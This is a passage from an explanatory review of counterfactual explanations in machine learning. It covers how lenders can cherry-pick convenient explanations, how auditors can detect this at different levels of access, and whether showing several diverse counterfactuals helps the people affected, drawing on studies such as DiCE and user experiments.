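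Only some of the remedies for p-hacking would help with counterfactuals. *Fairness Hacking* (2023), which is about a similar abuse of fairness measures, divides these remedies into technical and non-technical ones. One technical remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false positive falls back to about 5%. A correction like this would not help with counterfactuals, because there are no false positives to remove. One non-technical remedy, publishing negative results, does have an equivalent, which is disclosing the counterfactuals that the lender found but left out.

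Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also want researchers to adopt a practice from science and "pre-register" the assumptions and values built into their methods, so that auditors can check them, and then stick to those methods. This would make it harder to change the ranking after seeing the answers, but the ranking could still be a bad one, since a lender could pre-register a rule never to mention age.

They also want users, companies and developers to stop justifying models by flipping through candidate explanations in real time. But a motivated search doesn't tend to produce falsehoods here, so that isn't a reason to stop it. An applicant who suspects age discrimination and tries different ages until the decision flips has discovered a fact about the model. Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model a limited number of times, partly as a defence against explanation hacking, and they seem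 to be right. The danger comes from a lender that does all the searching and discloses only some of the results.

The comparison with p-hacking fits better when applied to what people infer from an explanation. If the applicant concludes that the model judges people on income and debt but not age, she has drawn a false general conclusion from a selected example, much like the reader of a p-hacked study.

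Explanation hacking is probably not unique to counterfactual methods, although Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest it is. *X Hacking* (2024) describes how an analyst can search through many defensible models for one whose feature-importance scores give the desired explanation. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) found that users of one automated model-building package were considerably more exposed to this risk than users of another. Unlike X-hackers, explanation hackers keep the same model and choose a different counterfactual. How much choice they have in practice is a separate question, but Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) point out in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* that different programs can explain the same decision differently. Hinns and colleagues find that outsiders can rarely detect deliberate selection.

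### Is a preference order enough?

Fernández-Loría and colleagues are much less worried about multiplicity. They used LendingClub data on 71,938 loans to simulate a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 23%. They explained each refusal by finding sets of the applicant's values that flipped the decision when replaced with average ones, where no smaller subset of those replacements would. One refused applicant had six explanations and another had fifteen. The only explanation the two applicants shared was that the loan was too large.

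They see this variety as an advantage. The same features had the highest importance scores for both applicants, which suggests that the lender refused them for similar reasons. But the lists of counterfactuals show that the two applicants had quite different options.

They respond to a complaint, which they attribute to Molnar, that multiple explanations are inconvenient because people prefer simple ones. They say that having several explanations is "not necessarily problematic". A developer can define a preference order over sets of features and show only the top explanation, or list the most relevant ones first. Their example is a man whose doctor's software warns him that his risk of a heart attack is high. It may be true that he would have had no warning if he were a woman, but this is little use to him. If the developer gives a change of sex an infinite cost, the program will look for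 changes to his daily habits instead.

The importance scores that might replace counterfactuals have problems of their own. In one test, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used Facebook Likes to predict who was over 50, and a 34-year-old ended up in the target group for an advert. They ran SHAP, a popular program that estimates Shapley values, five times on this decision and compared the three most important Likes from each run. Only Paul McCartney appeared in all five lists, so someone could rerun SHAP until it gave a convenient list, without changing the model. Their own method consistently found short counterfactuals, including five that each removed a single Like, such as Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley or Neil Young.

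In that case, hearing only one of the five would do little harm. The user might wrongly think that Paul McCartney was the only reason for the advert, but the other four are much the same sort of reason. The loan applicant loses far more if she hears {a,b} and not {g}, because {g} would lead her to do something completely different. How misleading a single counterfactual is therefore depends a lot on the others.

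A preference order doesn't solve this problem, because a unique answer leads people to the three false conclusions. An infinite penalty on changing sex keeps it out of the heart-attack advice, but the same penalty on changing age would keep age out of the loan applicant's explanation. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought a diverse set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the closest one. The reply also leaves open who should choose the order and whether the applicant should know there is one.

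When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced values with those expected for similar approved applicants, instead of the overall averages, the applicant with fifteen explanations had only one, which was an income $32,926 lower than expected. The model and the application had not changed. Raising the applicant's income to the overall average, an increase of less than half that amount, would still have been enough for approval, and so would asking for an average-sized loan.

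## How easily can a convenient counterfactual be picked, and can an auditor tell?

A lender that wants to keep a feature out of an explanation needs a valid counterfactual that doesn't change that feature. In the loan example this is easy, because {a,b} and {a,c} don't change the applicant's age. To find out how often real data offer such a choice, Brughmans and colleagues ran ten counterfactual programs on 40 datasets, each a table with between 5 and 168 features. They trained two classifiers on each dataset, a neural network and a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), and explained 200 decisions by each. They also ran SHAP and Anchors, which looks for rules such as "refuse anyone over 35 who earns less than $5,000 a month". Across all twelve programs, this makes 192,000 explanations.

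### One woman, ten programs

Brughmans and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case from the Adult dataset of US census records. It concerns a 26-year-old widow who works in local government and whose record gives her race as Native American. The model uses 14 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it predicts that she earns less. Nine of the ten programs found a counterfactual for her.

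| Program | Features changed | Changes race? | Changes sex? | Changes capital gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, closeness version | 1 | no | no | yes |
| NICE, sparsity version | 1 | no | no | yes |
| DiCE | 2 | no | no | yes |
| GeCo | 5 | yes | no | no |
| NICE, plausibility version | 6 | yes | no | yes |
| NICE, basic version | 6 | yes | no | yes |
| SEDC | 6 | no | yes | no |
| WIT | 7 | yes | no | no |
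| CFproto | 10 | no | yes | no |
| CBR | none found | – | – | – |

Suppose a bank used this model to decide on loans and didn't want to mention race or sex. It could report the result from DiCE or from either of the first two versions of NICE. If it wanted to draw attention to working hours instead, it could use CFproto. Together, the nine counterfactuals change every feature except capital losses, and no feature is changed in all nine.

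Some of the nine are implausible. SEDC turns the widow into a man who has never married and whose family role is "wife". GeCo makes her a married 17-year-old from Hong Kong.

The example also doesn't show that the model relied on race. The two versions of NICE that change her race also give her capital gains of $8,614, and the other two versions show that these gains were enough on their own, so the change of race was unnecessary. For GeCo and WIT, someone would have to put her original race back and run the model again to find out whether changing it mattered. So a bank that reported only the capital gains might not be hiding anything. Its explanation would also be as sparse as a counterfactual can be, since it would change only one feature.

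### Leaving features out and bringing them in

Brughmans and colleagues measure the lender's freedom with two percentages. If E₁, …, Eₙ are the change sets that the n programs return, and F is the set of all features, then

share that the lender can leave out = 1 − |E₁ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ| / |F|

share that the lender can bring in = |E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ| / |F|

The lender can leave out a feature if at least one program doesn't change it, and can include a feature if at least one program does. With all ten counterfactual programs, the lender could leave out 99.6% of the features on average. It could include 62.1% with the random forests and 63.3% with the neural networks. Adding SHAP and Anchors raised the share it could include to about 73%.

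A short explanation leaves out most features anyway, so the 99.6% is less bad than it sounds. A counterfactual that changes 1 of 14 features omits the other 13, or 93%, even if the lender had no other counterfactual to report. With the random forests, the sparsity version of NICE changed about 16% of the features on average, so it left out about 84% by itself.

The gap between 84% and 99.6% still matters a lot. A lender with only one program can cite only the features that program changes, which may be the ones it would rather not mention. With ten programs, there was nearly always another explanation that left those features out. In the Adult dataset, the figure rounds to 100% for both classifiers, so for almost everyone in the sample, no feature appeared in every explanation.

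A feature is unavoidable only if every valid counterfactual changes it. Suppose the lender in the loan example dropped its rule about age and approved only applicants with (a and b) or (a and c). Every valid change set would then contain a, so the lender would have to mention income and could leave out only three of the four features. Under the original model, {g} works without a higher income, so no feature is unavoidable. The ten programs find only some of the valid counterfactuals in each case, so a complete search could raise but not lower the share of features that a lender can leave out.

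The figure for bringing features in has a different weakness, because it includes unnecessary changes. GeCo changed 74% of the features on average. WIT and the basic version of NICE find the most similar person in the data who got the other decision and report every difference between the two people. A test for subset-minimality would remove many of these features. The four programs that aim only for closeness or sparsity could together bring in 36 to 37%, which is probably a fairer estimate of what a lender could include without padding the explanation.

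The share that a lender could bring in ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets but barely varied with the type of classifier. Even when the aim of the search is agreed, a lender still has a choice. Brughmans and colleagues group DiCE with the closeness version of NICE because both look for nearby counterfactuals, yet with the random forests, DiCE left unchanged 54% of the features that this version of NICE changed.

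### Who gains from the choice

Having many counterfactuals is useful when everyone involved wants the same thing. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, with adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who might challenge it. The engineers can learn about the model from every counterfactual, but the bank can choose which one to show and has no incentive to choose one that would help the customer's case. On a set of German credit records with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant.

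They conclude that explanations of this kind are pointless or even harmful in adversarial settings. That conclusion is too strong for someone who cares more about getting a loan than winning a dispute. Our applicant would get the loan through {a,b} whatever the lender's motive for telling her about it, and a lender that makes money from reliable borrowers has some reason to tell her. Many real cases are partly cooperative and partly adversarial.

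Hiding discrimination is the best-known motive for selecting an explanation, but Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, also describe companies that want to avoid blame, promote their beliefs or make money. The explanations selected for these purposes could all be true. After an accident, the maker of a self-driving car could choose an explanation that points to human error rather than a design flaw. A group that wants stricter immigration rules could explain a model's predictions of how well immigrants integrate by citing language skills but not government support. A recruiter could tell a rejected applicant that knowing Python would have got them to the next round, and advertise a Python course next to the explanation.

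In another of their examples, the model's decisions are fair, but the hiring company chooses which explanations to give. Applicants it likes get short, practical ones. Older applicants, or those with certain health conditions, get explanations listing changes they could hardly make. Someone who tested only the model's decisions would find nothing wrong.

A company can pick a convenient counterfactual without changing the model. Goethals and colleagues point out that it can switch to another program for generating explanations, adjust the settings, or rerun a program that makes random choices until it likes the result. DiCE lets users list the features that may appear in an explanation. A company might have good reasons for doing this, such as avoiding repeating a stereotype, but Goethals and colleagues doubt that companies should make that decision alone.

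### Cherry-picking as a matter of rank

To call an explanation cherry-picked, we need to say what the company should have reported instead. In Hinns and colleagues' definition, the company specifies its model, the programs it uses to find counterfactuals, and a selection rule that ranks the results and breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first.

The selection rule in their main example is to change as few features as possible, with ties broken by the order of the list. The earlier discussion of distance measures used two of their five candidates, and the full list looks like this:

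| | Income | Sex | Job | Age | Rank by features changed | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | female | temporary | 30 | | |
| Candidate 1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate 2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate 3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Candidate 4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Candidate 5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 5 | 5 |

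Candidate 1 changes two features and ranks first, so reporting any of the others is cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues write that a lender who doesn't want to mention the applicant's sex chooses candidate 4. This must be a slip, because candidate 4 changes her sex to male. The lender would have to choose candidate 2 or 3.

Suppose the lender chooses candidate 3 and an auditor asks why. The lender can say that its rule was to report the closest counterfactual, measured by straight-line distance after rescaling income and age. Candidate 3 ranks first under that rule and the distance measure is standard, so the choice looks proper. The auditor cannot tell that the lender adopted the measure after seeing the candidates. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", because the lender leaves out the rule it really followed.

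A lender that had reported candidate 2 couldn't justify its choice with the same distance measure, which ranks that candidate fourth. But by Amgoud and Cooper's theorem, any valid counterfactual made of new values comes first in some ranking, so the lender only has to find a ranking that sounds reasonable. Here it could say that it never suggests a change of sex, since applicants can't act on it, and that it ranks the other candidates by the number of features changed. Plenty of honest developers use the same kind of filter. Candidates 2 and 3 then tie for first, and the lender can report candidate 2 because it appears earlier in the list.

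If the lender had announced the filter from the start and followed it, reporting candidate 2 would not count as cherry-picking under this definition, although the applicant would be just as unlikely to learn that her sex mattered. Hinns and colleagues accept this. They assume the rule is sound and ask only whether the lender followed it.

The definition also compares an explanation only with the other counterfactuals that the specified programs produce. An applicant who finds a better one herself therefore hasn't proved that the lender cherry-picked. The lender could reply that its search missed hers, which might well be true because most searches are incomplete.

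### What an auditor can check

Whether an auditor can detect cherry-picking depends on what the lender hands over. Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. The random seeds in the table are numbers that set a program's random choices, so rerunning it with the same seed gives the same result.

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The model, programs, selection rule, code and seeds, as stated by the lender | Whether the stated procedure produces the reported counterfactual and ranks it first |
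| Partial | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the stated procedure could have produced it |
| Explanations only | The explanations that applicants received | Very little |

Explanations alone reveal little because very different models can produce the same one. Suppose our applicant's letter mentions only {a,b}. A lender whose model ignored age, and approved on (a and b) or (a and c), could have sent her the same letter. She learns only that the model refused her actual application and would have approved one with a higher income and lower debt. Hinns and colleagues state the general proposition that if the lender could be using any model and any method, then any explanation is possible, and nobody can rule out that a better one existed.

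Applicants or journalists who collect many letters can sometimes do better if they know what kind of model the lender claims to use. Many retail banks use linear scorecards, which add up points for each feature. On such a scorecard, a higher income either helps everyone or hurts everyone. If a bank told applicants of one sex that a higher income would have been enough, and applicants of the other that a lower income would have been, its claim to use a linear scorecard could not be true. Hinns and colleagues give a toy example of this pattern.

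With full access, an auditor can rerun the whole procedure. Hinns and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset with a random forest, running DiCE with ten seeds to get ten candidates per person. They then simulated a company that secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. When the company claimed to report the closest candidate, the auditor found discrepancies within the first 10 cases. When it claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, the first 10 cases showed none, but in 8 of the first 100 the company's choice was worse than the best candidate.

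The difference comes from ties. Two candidates are almost never exactly the same distance from the original, but they often change the same number of features. If the rule ranks candidates by the number of features changed, the company can usually find an inoffensive one that ranks equally well. A rule that produces fewer ties is therefore easier to audit.

These results are more encouraging for auditors than Hinns and colleagues suggest. If 8% of cases reveal a discrepancy, an auditor who checks 10 at random has about a 43% chance of finding none (0.92¹⁰), but one who checks 36 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. One discrepancy is enough, because an honest company's results would match the rerun exactly. A company that invents its rule afterwards will also find it harder to pass when the auditor checks hundreds of cases, because a single rule has to rank every reported explanation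 first. Only a rule that includes the avoidance, such as a filter on sex, would be sure to pass.

An auditor can prove that a company cherry-picked by finding one better candidate, but may have to check every candidate to rule out cherry-picking. The loan applicant's four yes/no features allow 15 change sets, and 30 such features would allow more than a billion.

Partial access makes honest and dishonest selection harder to tell apart. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE 200 times on the same 500 people, allowing changes to any feature in half the runs and only to non-sensitive features in the other half. They paired the runs by seed, and in 25 of the 100 pairs the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, even though it had fewer to choose from. This can happen because DiCE, in the mode they used, stops at the first set of changes it finds that flips the decision,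 and the restriction sometimes keeps it from making unnecessary changes.

The seed affected model training in half of the pairs and the search for counterfactuals in the other half. The search seeds caused more of the variation. An auditor who doesn't know the seed therefore can't tell from one average whether a company restricted its search.

However, a more obvious check for an auditor is which features the explanations mention, rather than how many they change. Hinns and colleagues compared scores for sparsity, closeness and plausibility, but didn't test whether an auditor could detect the restriction by counting which features appeared. If none of 500 explanations mentioned sex, and unrestricted runs on the same people often did, the auditor would have strong evidence of a filter. This wouldn't prove dishonesty, because the company might have said openly that it excludes features people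 can't change, but the auditor could then ask what the filter had excluded.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

Publishing the code and the seed lets other people reproduce an explanation, but it doesn't show how many seeds the lender tried first. Suppose nine out of ten runs of a random search produce an explanation that mentions age. A lender that tries 20 seeds has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one explanation without age. It can then publish that seed, and everyone who reruns the program will get the same explanation.

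Hinns and colleagues therefore want the lender to commit to its procedure before it sees any results. They suggest that lenders choose seeds by a general policy or combine the results from several seeds. They also want lenders to disclose every setting and to limit searches by the number of steps, not by time, since a faster computer gets further in a minute. For sectors such as banking, they recommend common standards for the selection rule, the permitted changes and the search programs. These standards would also stop a lender from registering a self-serving procedure.

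Research on choosing between models also supports committing in advance. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can choose a self-serving model from several equally accurate ones and still pass an audit of its code and data, but not an audit that also checks the model against a search plan registered beforehand.

Others put more weight on outside supervision. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which methods companies should use in which situations, with independent auditors to check that they do. Until then, they would require companies to disclose their method and settings. Brughmans and colleagues think the most workable solution is for companies to document their reasons for every choice, from the data to the explanation program, and submit them to a third party, who would judge whether the company had properly considered the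 interests of the person affected. This review could catch a harmful filter that a company had openly declared, which checking only whether the company followed its stated rule would not.

Even a well-chosen procedure can give misleading results if the company has tampered with the model. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that developers can train a model so that its counterfactuals look fair to an auditor when they aren't.

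Given these difficulties, Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an auditor who can run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly, using data that the auditor chooses. This is clearly a better way to find out whether a model penalises age than studying letters to applicants. The auditor could take every refused applicant aged 50 or over, change the age to 49, and count how many applications the model now approves. In the loan example it would approve all of them, whichever explanations the lender had chosen to give.

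But testing the model can't replace checking the explanations. The hiring company that gives older applicants useless advice would pass any test of its decisions, so an auditor would have to compare the explanations that different groups received. And our applicant couldn't use a direct test for age bias to find out what she could do to get the loan.

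## Does showing several counterfactuals help?

The obvious remedy is to give our applicant several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues favoured a diverse set partly because a single counterfactual may involve something the person can't change, even when another change would also have worked. A letter listing both {g} (being under 50) and {a,b} (higher income and lower debt) would avoid this problem.

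Wachter and colleagues said little about how to find a set of counterfactuals. One idea was to run the search from different starting points, since each run might settle in a different local optimum. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, pointed out that this fails for linear classifiers, such as scorecards, because Wachter and colleagues' formula then has only one minimum and every search ends there.

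### Ruling out earlier answers

Russell's alternative method finds the closest counterfactual, forbids the changes it used, and searches again. If forbidding a change would leave no way to flip the decision, the method allows that change again. It stops when two searches in a row return the same counterfactual.

We can run this on the loan example, because the lender's model is equivalent to a linear one. It could give 2 points for a higher income, 1 for lower debt, 1 for a longer time in the job and 3 for being under 50, and approve anyone with at least 3 points. Suppose the changes have distances of 2 for income, 1 for debt, 2 for time in the job and 5 for age, as in one of the earlier examples. The search goes like this:

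1. The closest counterfactual is {a,b}, so the program forbids changes to income and debt.
2. The closest remaining counterfactual is {g}. Forbidding a change of age as well would leave only time in the job, which isn't enough, so the program lifts that ban.
3. The next search returns {g} again, and the program stops.

The applicant hears about {a,b} and {g} but not {a,c}, because {a,c} also requires the higher income that the program has forbidden. If every change instead counts as 1, the search starts with {g}. It then finds both {a,b} and {a,c}, because it can't forbid changing income once it has forbidden changing age. The distance measure therefore affects both the number and order of the explanations she gets.

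Russell notes that people also benefit from learning that no other explanation exists. But a person can't conclude this from the end of the program's list, since in the first run the program stopped before listing {a,c}.

### How DiCE builds a set

DiCE, one of the programs in the audit experiments above, searches for all the counterfactuals in a set at once. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed it for any model whose output changes smoothly enough for a search to follow its slope, which includes neural networks. Someone chooses the number of counterfactuals, k, and the program looks for the c₁, …, cₖ that minimise

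(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that don't get the desired decision y. The second is their average distance from the actual application x. The third rewards diversity, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much distance and diversity count.

Mothilal and colleagues use a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), where z is the model's raw output in favour of approval before conversion to a probability. The penalty is 1 when the probability of repayment is 50% and falls to zero at about 73%, so raising the score further doesn't reduce the loss. Wachter and colleagues' squared gap would instead keep moving the application towards a target score. If a model approves anyone with a probability of repayment above 50%, aiming for 100% would require unnecessarily large changes.

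K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Each counterfactual is at distance 0 from itself, so the diagonal entries are all 1. With two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, the determinant is

det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + d)²

Two identical counterfactuals score 0. At distance 1 the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, at distance 3 it is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, and at distance 9 it is still only 0.99. The term is therefore good at preventing near-copies, but it scores very different counterfactuals only slightly higher than moderately different ones.

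Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) give an example with New York properties in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*. Two condos in Queens, one with an extra bedroom and 100 fewer square feet, score 0.786. A small Manhattan condo and a much larger Brooklyn house, which differ in every feature, score 0.983. Someone who saw only the 0.786 might not guess how similar the two Queens condos are.

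DiCE starts from random values and adjusts them for up to 5,000 steps. After it finds counterfactuals, it modifies them to make them sparser. Users can weight features differently or limit their range (for example, no income above 200,000). *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) calls DiCE the de facto standard for diverse sets, and *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses the same kind of determinant as DiCE.

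### What should differ?

The determinant rewards distance, but two counterfactuals that are far apart can still give a person the same reason. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 33 methods and found that researchers mean several things by diversity.

Some researchers want the counterfactuals to change different features, to give people different options. {a,b} and {g} are diverse in this sense, and Russell's rules favour this kind of diversity. Most methods, including DiCE, look for different values instead. In the earlier example, the lender adds up income and savings, and the applicant is 10 short. She could raise income by 9 and savings by 1, or income by 1 and savings by 9. These counterfactuals are quite far apart, but both involve raising the same two features.

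Other methods divide the possible inputs into regions and look for a counterfactual in each. The user might define the regions, for example by age group, or they can come from the model, as in *DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025). *DCFO* explains why a standard method called Local Outlier Factor has flagged a case as unusual, such as an odd temperature reading from a factory sensor. Local Outlier Factor compares how crowded the data are around a case with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours. Its score can jump when a small change gives the case new neighbours, and searches that rely on the score changing smoothly fail at these jumps.

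Amico and colleagues group points into regions where every point has the same neighbours and the same neighbours' neighbours. Within each region the score changes smoothly, so the program can search there. It can also return several diverse counterfactuals. But counterfactuals from different regions don't necessarily give different reasons. Two on opposite sides of a border have different neighbours, yet both might just lower the temperature by slightly different amounts.

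A set can also contain counterfactuals that are good in different ways, such as one that changes few features and one that stays close to the original. The developer then doesn't have to choose a single trade-off, which the multi-criteria methods described earlier require. Laugel and colleagues think this kind of variety fits the purpose of a set well, because nobody knows the person's preferences in advance. They add that people must be able to see the difference. An applicant can tell that one explanation is shorter than another, but not that one lies in a denser part of the lender's data.

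They are least convinced by diversity of values, although it is the goal of 24 of the 33 methods. They see it as a stand-in for diversity of actions that has some use for engineers who want to know where a model's decision boundary lies. This seems right for our applicant, who would learn much less from two counterfactuals that require different amounts of extra income than from {a,b} and {g}.

*Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues, 2026) adapts DiCE to account for differences that people don't notice. The recipient first defines which values count as, for instance, a low, medium or high temperature, and the program measures the size of each change on that scale. A rise from one clearly medium temperature to another counts as no change, so the search favours changes the person would recognise. Bensalem and colleagues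 warn that a counterfactual can be deceptive if the recipient notices only some of its changes, because the decision may depend on the others too.

### A set is still a selection

A larger number of explanations doesn't guarantee that the important one is among them. Suppose the lender gives our applicant two counterfactuals, using the same distances as before (2 for income, 1 for debt, 2 for time in the job, 5 for age). Asael and colleagues score a set by giving diversity a weight of 2/3 and subtracting 1/3 of the average distance from the applicant, following DiCE. The possible pairs of minimal counterfactuals then score as follows:

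| Pair | Average distance from applicant | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b} and {a,c} | 3.5 | 0.94 | −0.54 |
| {a,b} and {g} | 4.0 | 0.99 | −0.67 |
| {a,c} and {g} | 4.5 | 0.99 | −0.84 |

The best pair leaves out age. Including {g} would make the set more varied in any ordinary sense, but the determinant is already so close to its maximum that including it would add only 0.05, too little to offset {g}'s greater distance.

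This pair could even mislead the applicant more than a single counterfactual would. Both explanations include a higher income, so she might reasonably infer that nobody in her position could get the loan without earning more, when being under 50 would have been enough.

If the lender shows three counterfactuals instead of two, the set includes {g}. But if a change of age counts as 7 instead of 5, the best set of three is {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,b,c}. The third contains an unnecessary change, and removing that change would produce a copy of one of the others. If the lender tells the program not to change age, {g} can't appear in a set of any size.

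The lender can't use the diversity score to decide how many counterfactuals to show, because adding one never raises the score. When every change counts 1, {a,b} and {g} score 0.94 together, but all three minimal counterfactuals score 0.81. Laugel and colleagues point out that many programs eventually produce redundant counterfactuals when asked for more. They also note that programs that rely only on random choices for variety can't guarantee it, and may return several nearly identical counterfactuals.

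The choice of program also matters. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* tested whether similar inputs get similar sets of explanations, and its own method did better than DiCE on most measures. Two applicants with almost identical finances could therefore get noticeably different lists from one program and similar lists from another.

### Diverse but unrealistic

Making counterfactuals differ more from one another can produce cases that don't exist. Asael and colleagues took a one-bedroom Manhattan condo of 679 square feet, which a model valued at less than $1 million, and used DiCE to generate three counterfactuals. One still had a single bedroom and bathroom but was 1,750 square feet. Another had six bedrooms, three bathrooms and 4,103 square feet, although no Manhattan property in their example has more than four bedrooms.

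They check for such cases with rules that hold for every record in the data. For example, if one condo has more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another, it is at least as large. The 1,750-square-foot condo breaks this rule, because the data include a smaller one with two bedrooms and two bathrooms. Their program moves each of DiCE's suggestions to the nearest property that breaks no rule, then checks that the model still values it above $1 million. If it doesn't, the program starts a new search from that property.

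On four datasets, between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule, and none of theirs did. Diversity fell only slightly, from an average score of 0.979 to 0.913 on the property data and by less than 0.02 on the other three datasets. However, the experiments covered only ten cases per dataset, and the test is strict, since a conflict with a single record is enough to fail it. A rule that no past record breaks may also have exceptions in future, so a lender that used such rules could withhold options from applicants whose circumstances are unusual but possible.

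The corrected set for the Manhattan condo also shows that the diversity score is a poor measure of how much the reasons differ. One counterfactual has three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet, another has four bedrooms and 2,365 square feet, and the last has four bedrooms, two bathrooms and 3,075 square feet. The set scores 0.88, but all three make the condo at least twice as large. None moves it to another neighbourhood, because Asael and colleagues had ruled that out in advance.

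### Images and text

A varied set of counterfactual images can show that a network relies on something its developers didn't intend. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea of ruling out earlier answers to images. Its program alters a photo until the network's decision flips, then searches again while blocking changes in the same direction. A second network, trained to generate realistic images, keeps the altered photos plausible.

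One test used a network that labels faces as blond or not blond. One counterfactual flipped the decision by darkening the person's hair, as expected. Another flipped it by changing features associated with being male or female, for instance by adding a beard. Someone who saw only the first counterfactual would probably conclude that the network was working properly.

To measure diversity, Bender and colleagues generated two counterfactuals per photo and compared the directions of the changes. A score near 0 means that both made the same changes. For the blond label, their program scored 75.5, and three earlier programs scored between 39.2 and 51.9. Each image still usually had only one or two distinct counterfactuals.

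Bender and colleagues also tested whether counterfactuals help to repair a network. In one test, the network was supposed to judge the brightness of a small square but had learned to rely on the background. A simulated user who knew the right answers labelled the counterfactuals, and the network trained on them, which removed 93.4% of its errors. When they switched off the part of the program that prevents new counterfactuals from repeating earlier changes, the diversity score fell from 95.5 to 7.4, but the repair still removed 89.9% of the errors. Variety made only a small difference, probably because the network had one main flaw and a single good counterfactual was enough to expose it. A network with several flaws would be a better test of whether variety helps.

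For text, a counterfactual can be a set of words to remove. Russell credits David Martens and Foster Provost with first using the technique, in 2013, to explain how a program classified websites. It would be simple to forbid words that an earlier counterfactual removed, but different words can reflect the same reason. If removing either "casino" or "roulette" changes how a program classifies a page, the two counterfactuals give much the same explanation, like the five Facebook Likes in the earlier advert example. The counterfactuals in a useful set would have to differ in meaning, which is harder to measure than a difference in words.

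### Do people do better with several?

Most of the evidence so far comes from scores that researchers calculate without involving users. Mothilal and colleagues tried to approximate a test of understanding by assuming that a person would guess the model's decision on a new case from the most similar example they had seen. A simple program that guessed this way from DiCE's counterfactuals predicted the model's decisions on nearby cases about as well as LIME, a popular program that fits a simple model around a single case. The researchers acknowledged that this can't replace experiments with people. Such experiments are fairly rare. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), cite a survey of more than 100 counterfactual methods which found that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users.

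Some support for showing several comes from teaching. Laugel and colleagues cite research on medical students in which a single analogy for a complex concept created a high risk of misconceptions, while several carefully chosen ones helped. They also cite a 2023 study by Clara Bove and colleagues of "plural counterfactual examples" for non-experts. It found that giving people several explanations improved both their understanding, measured objectively, and their satisfaction. This bears directly on the number of counterfactuals, although it doesn't tell us whether people would make better plans with them. (Two of Bove's co-authors also worked on the review.)

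Upadhyay and colleagues tested people's plans by asking participants recruited online to act as career counsellors for students who had been turned down for an internship. Each student had a rating of zero to five stars in four skills. The participants chose up to four courses for the student to take over three semesters, and each course added one star in one skill. Their goals were to get the student accepted and to use as few semesters as possible, and they earned a larger bonus for a faster successful plan.

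The model that decided on applications did not include the course timetable, which stands in for the many facts about a person's life that a lender's model leaves out. On "aligned" timetables, a student could follow the counterfactual's advice in two semesters. On "misaligned" ones, the same advice took three semesters, although another plan would have taken two.

In the first experiment, 100 participants saw either one counterfactual or "reason codes", a list of the three most important skills in order, without any target ratings. Everyone did some tasks with each. In the third experiment, 102 participants saw either two counterfactuals or reason codes, and there was an extra "semi-aligned" timetable on which only one of the two counterfactuals could be completed in two semesters. (The second experiment compared reason codes with a bar chart of each skill's importance, and the chart did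 no better.)

| | One counterfactual | Reason codes (experiment 1) | Two counterfactuals | Reason codes (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Semesters, aligned | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Semesters, semi-aligned | – | – | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Semesters, misaligned | 2.90 | 2.47 | 2.95 | 2.36 |

The semester figures are averages for successful plans, which always took two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means nearly all of them took three.

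A single counterfactual did not significantly improve the acceptance rate over reason codes, but two counterfactuals raised it by almost 16 percentage points. Neither experiment compared one counterfactual with two, so the second counterfactual may not account for all of the difference. The participants were different, the third experiment had an extra type of timetable, and about five points of the apparent improvement come from reason codes doing worse the second time. The results suggest that a second counterfactual helps people get accepted, but they don't show by how much.

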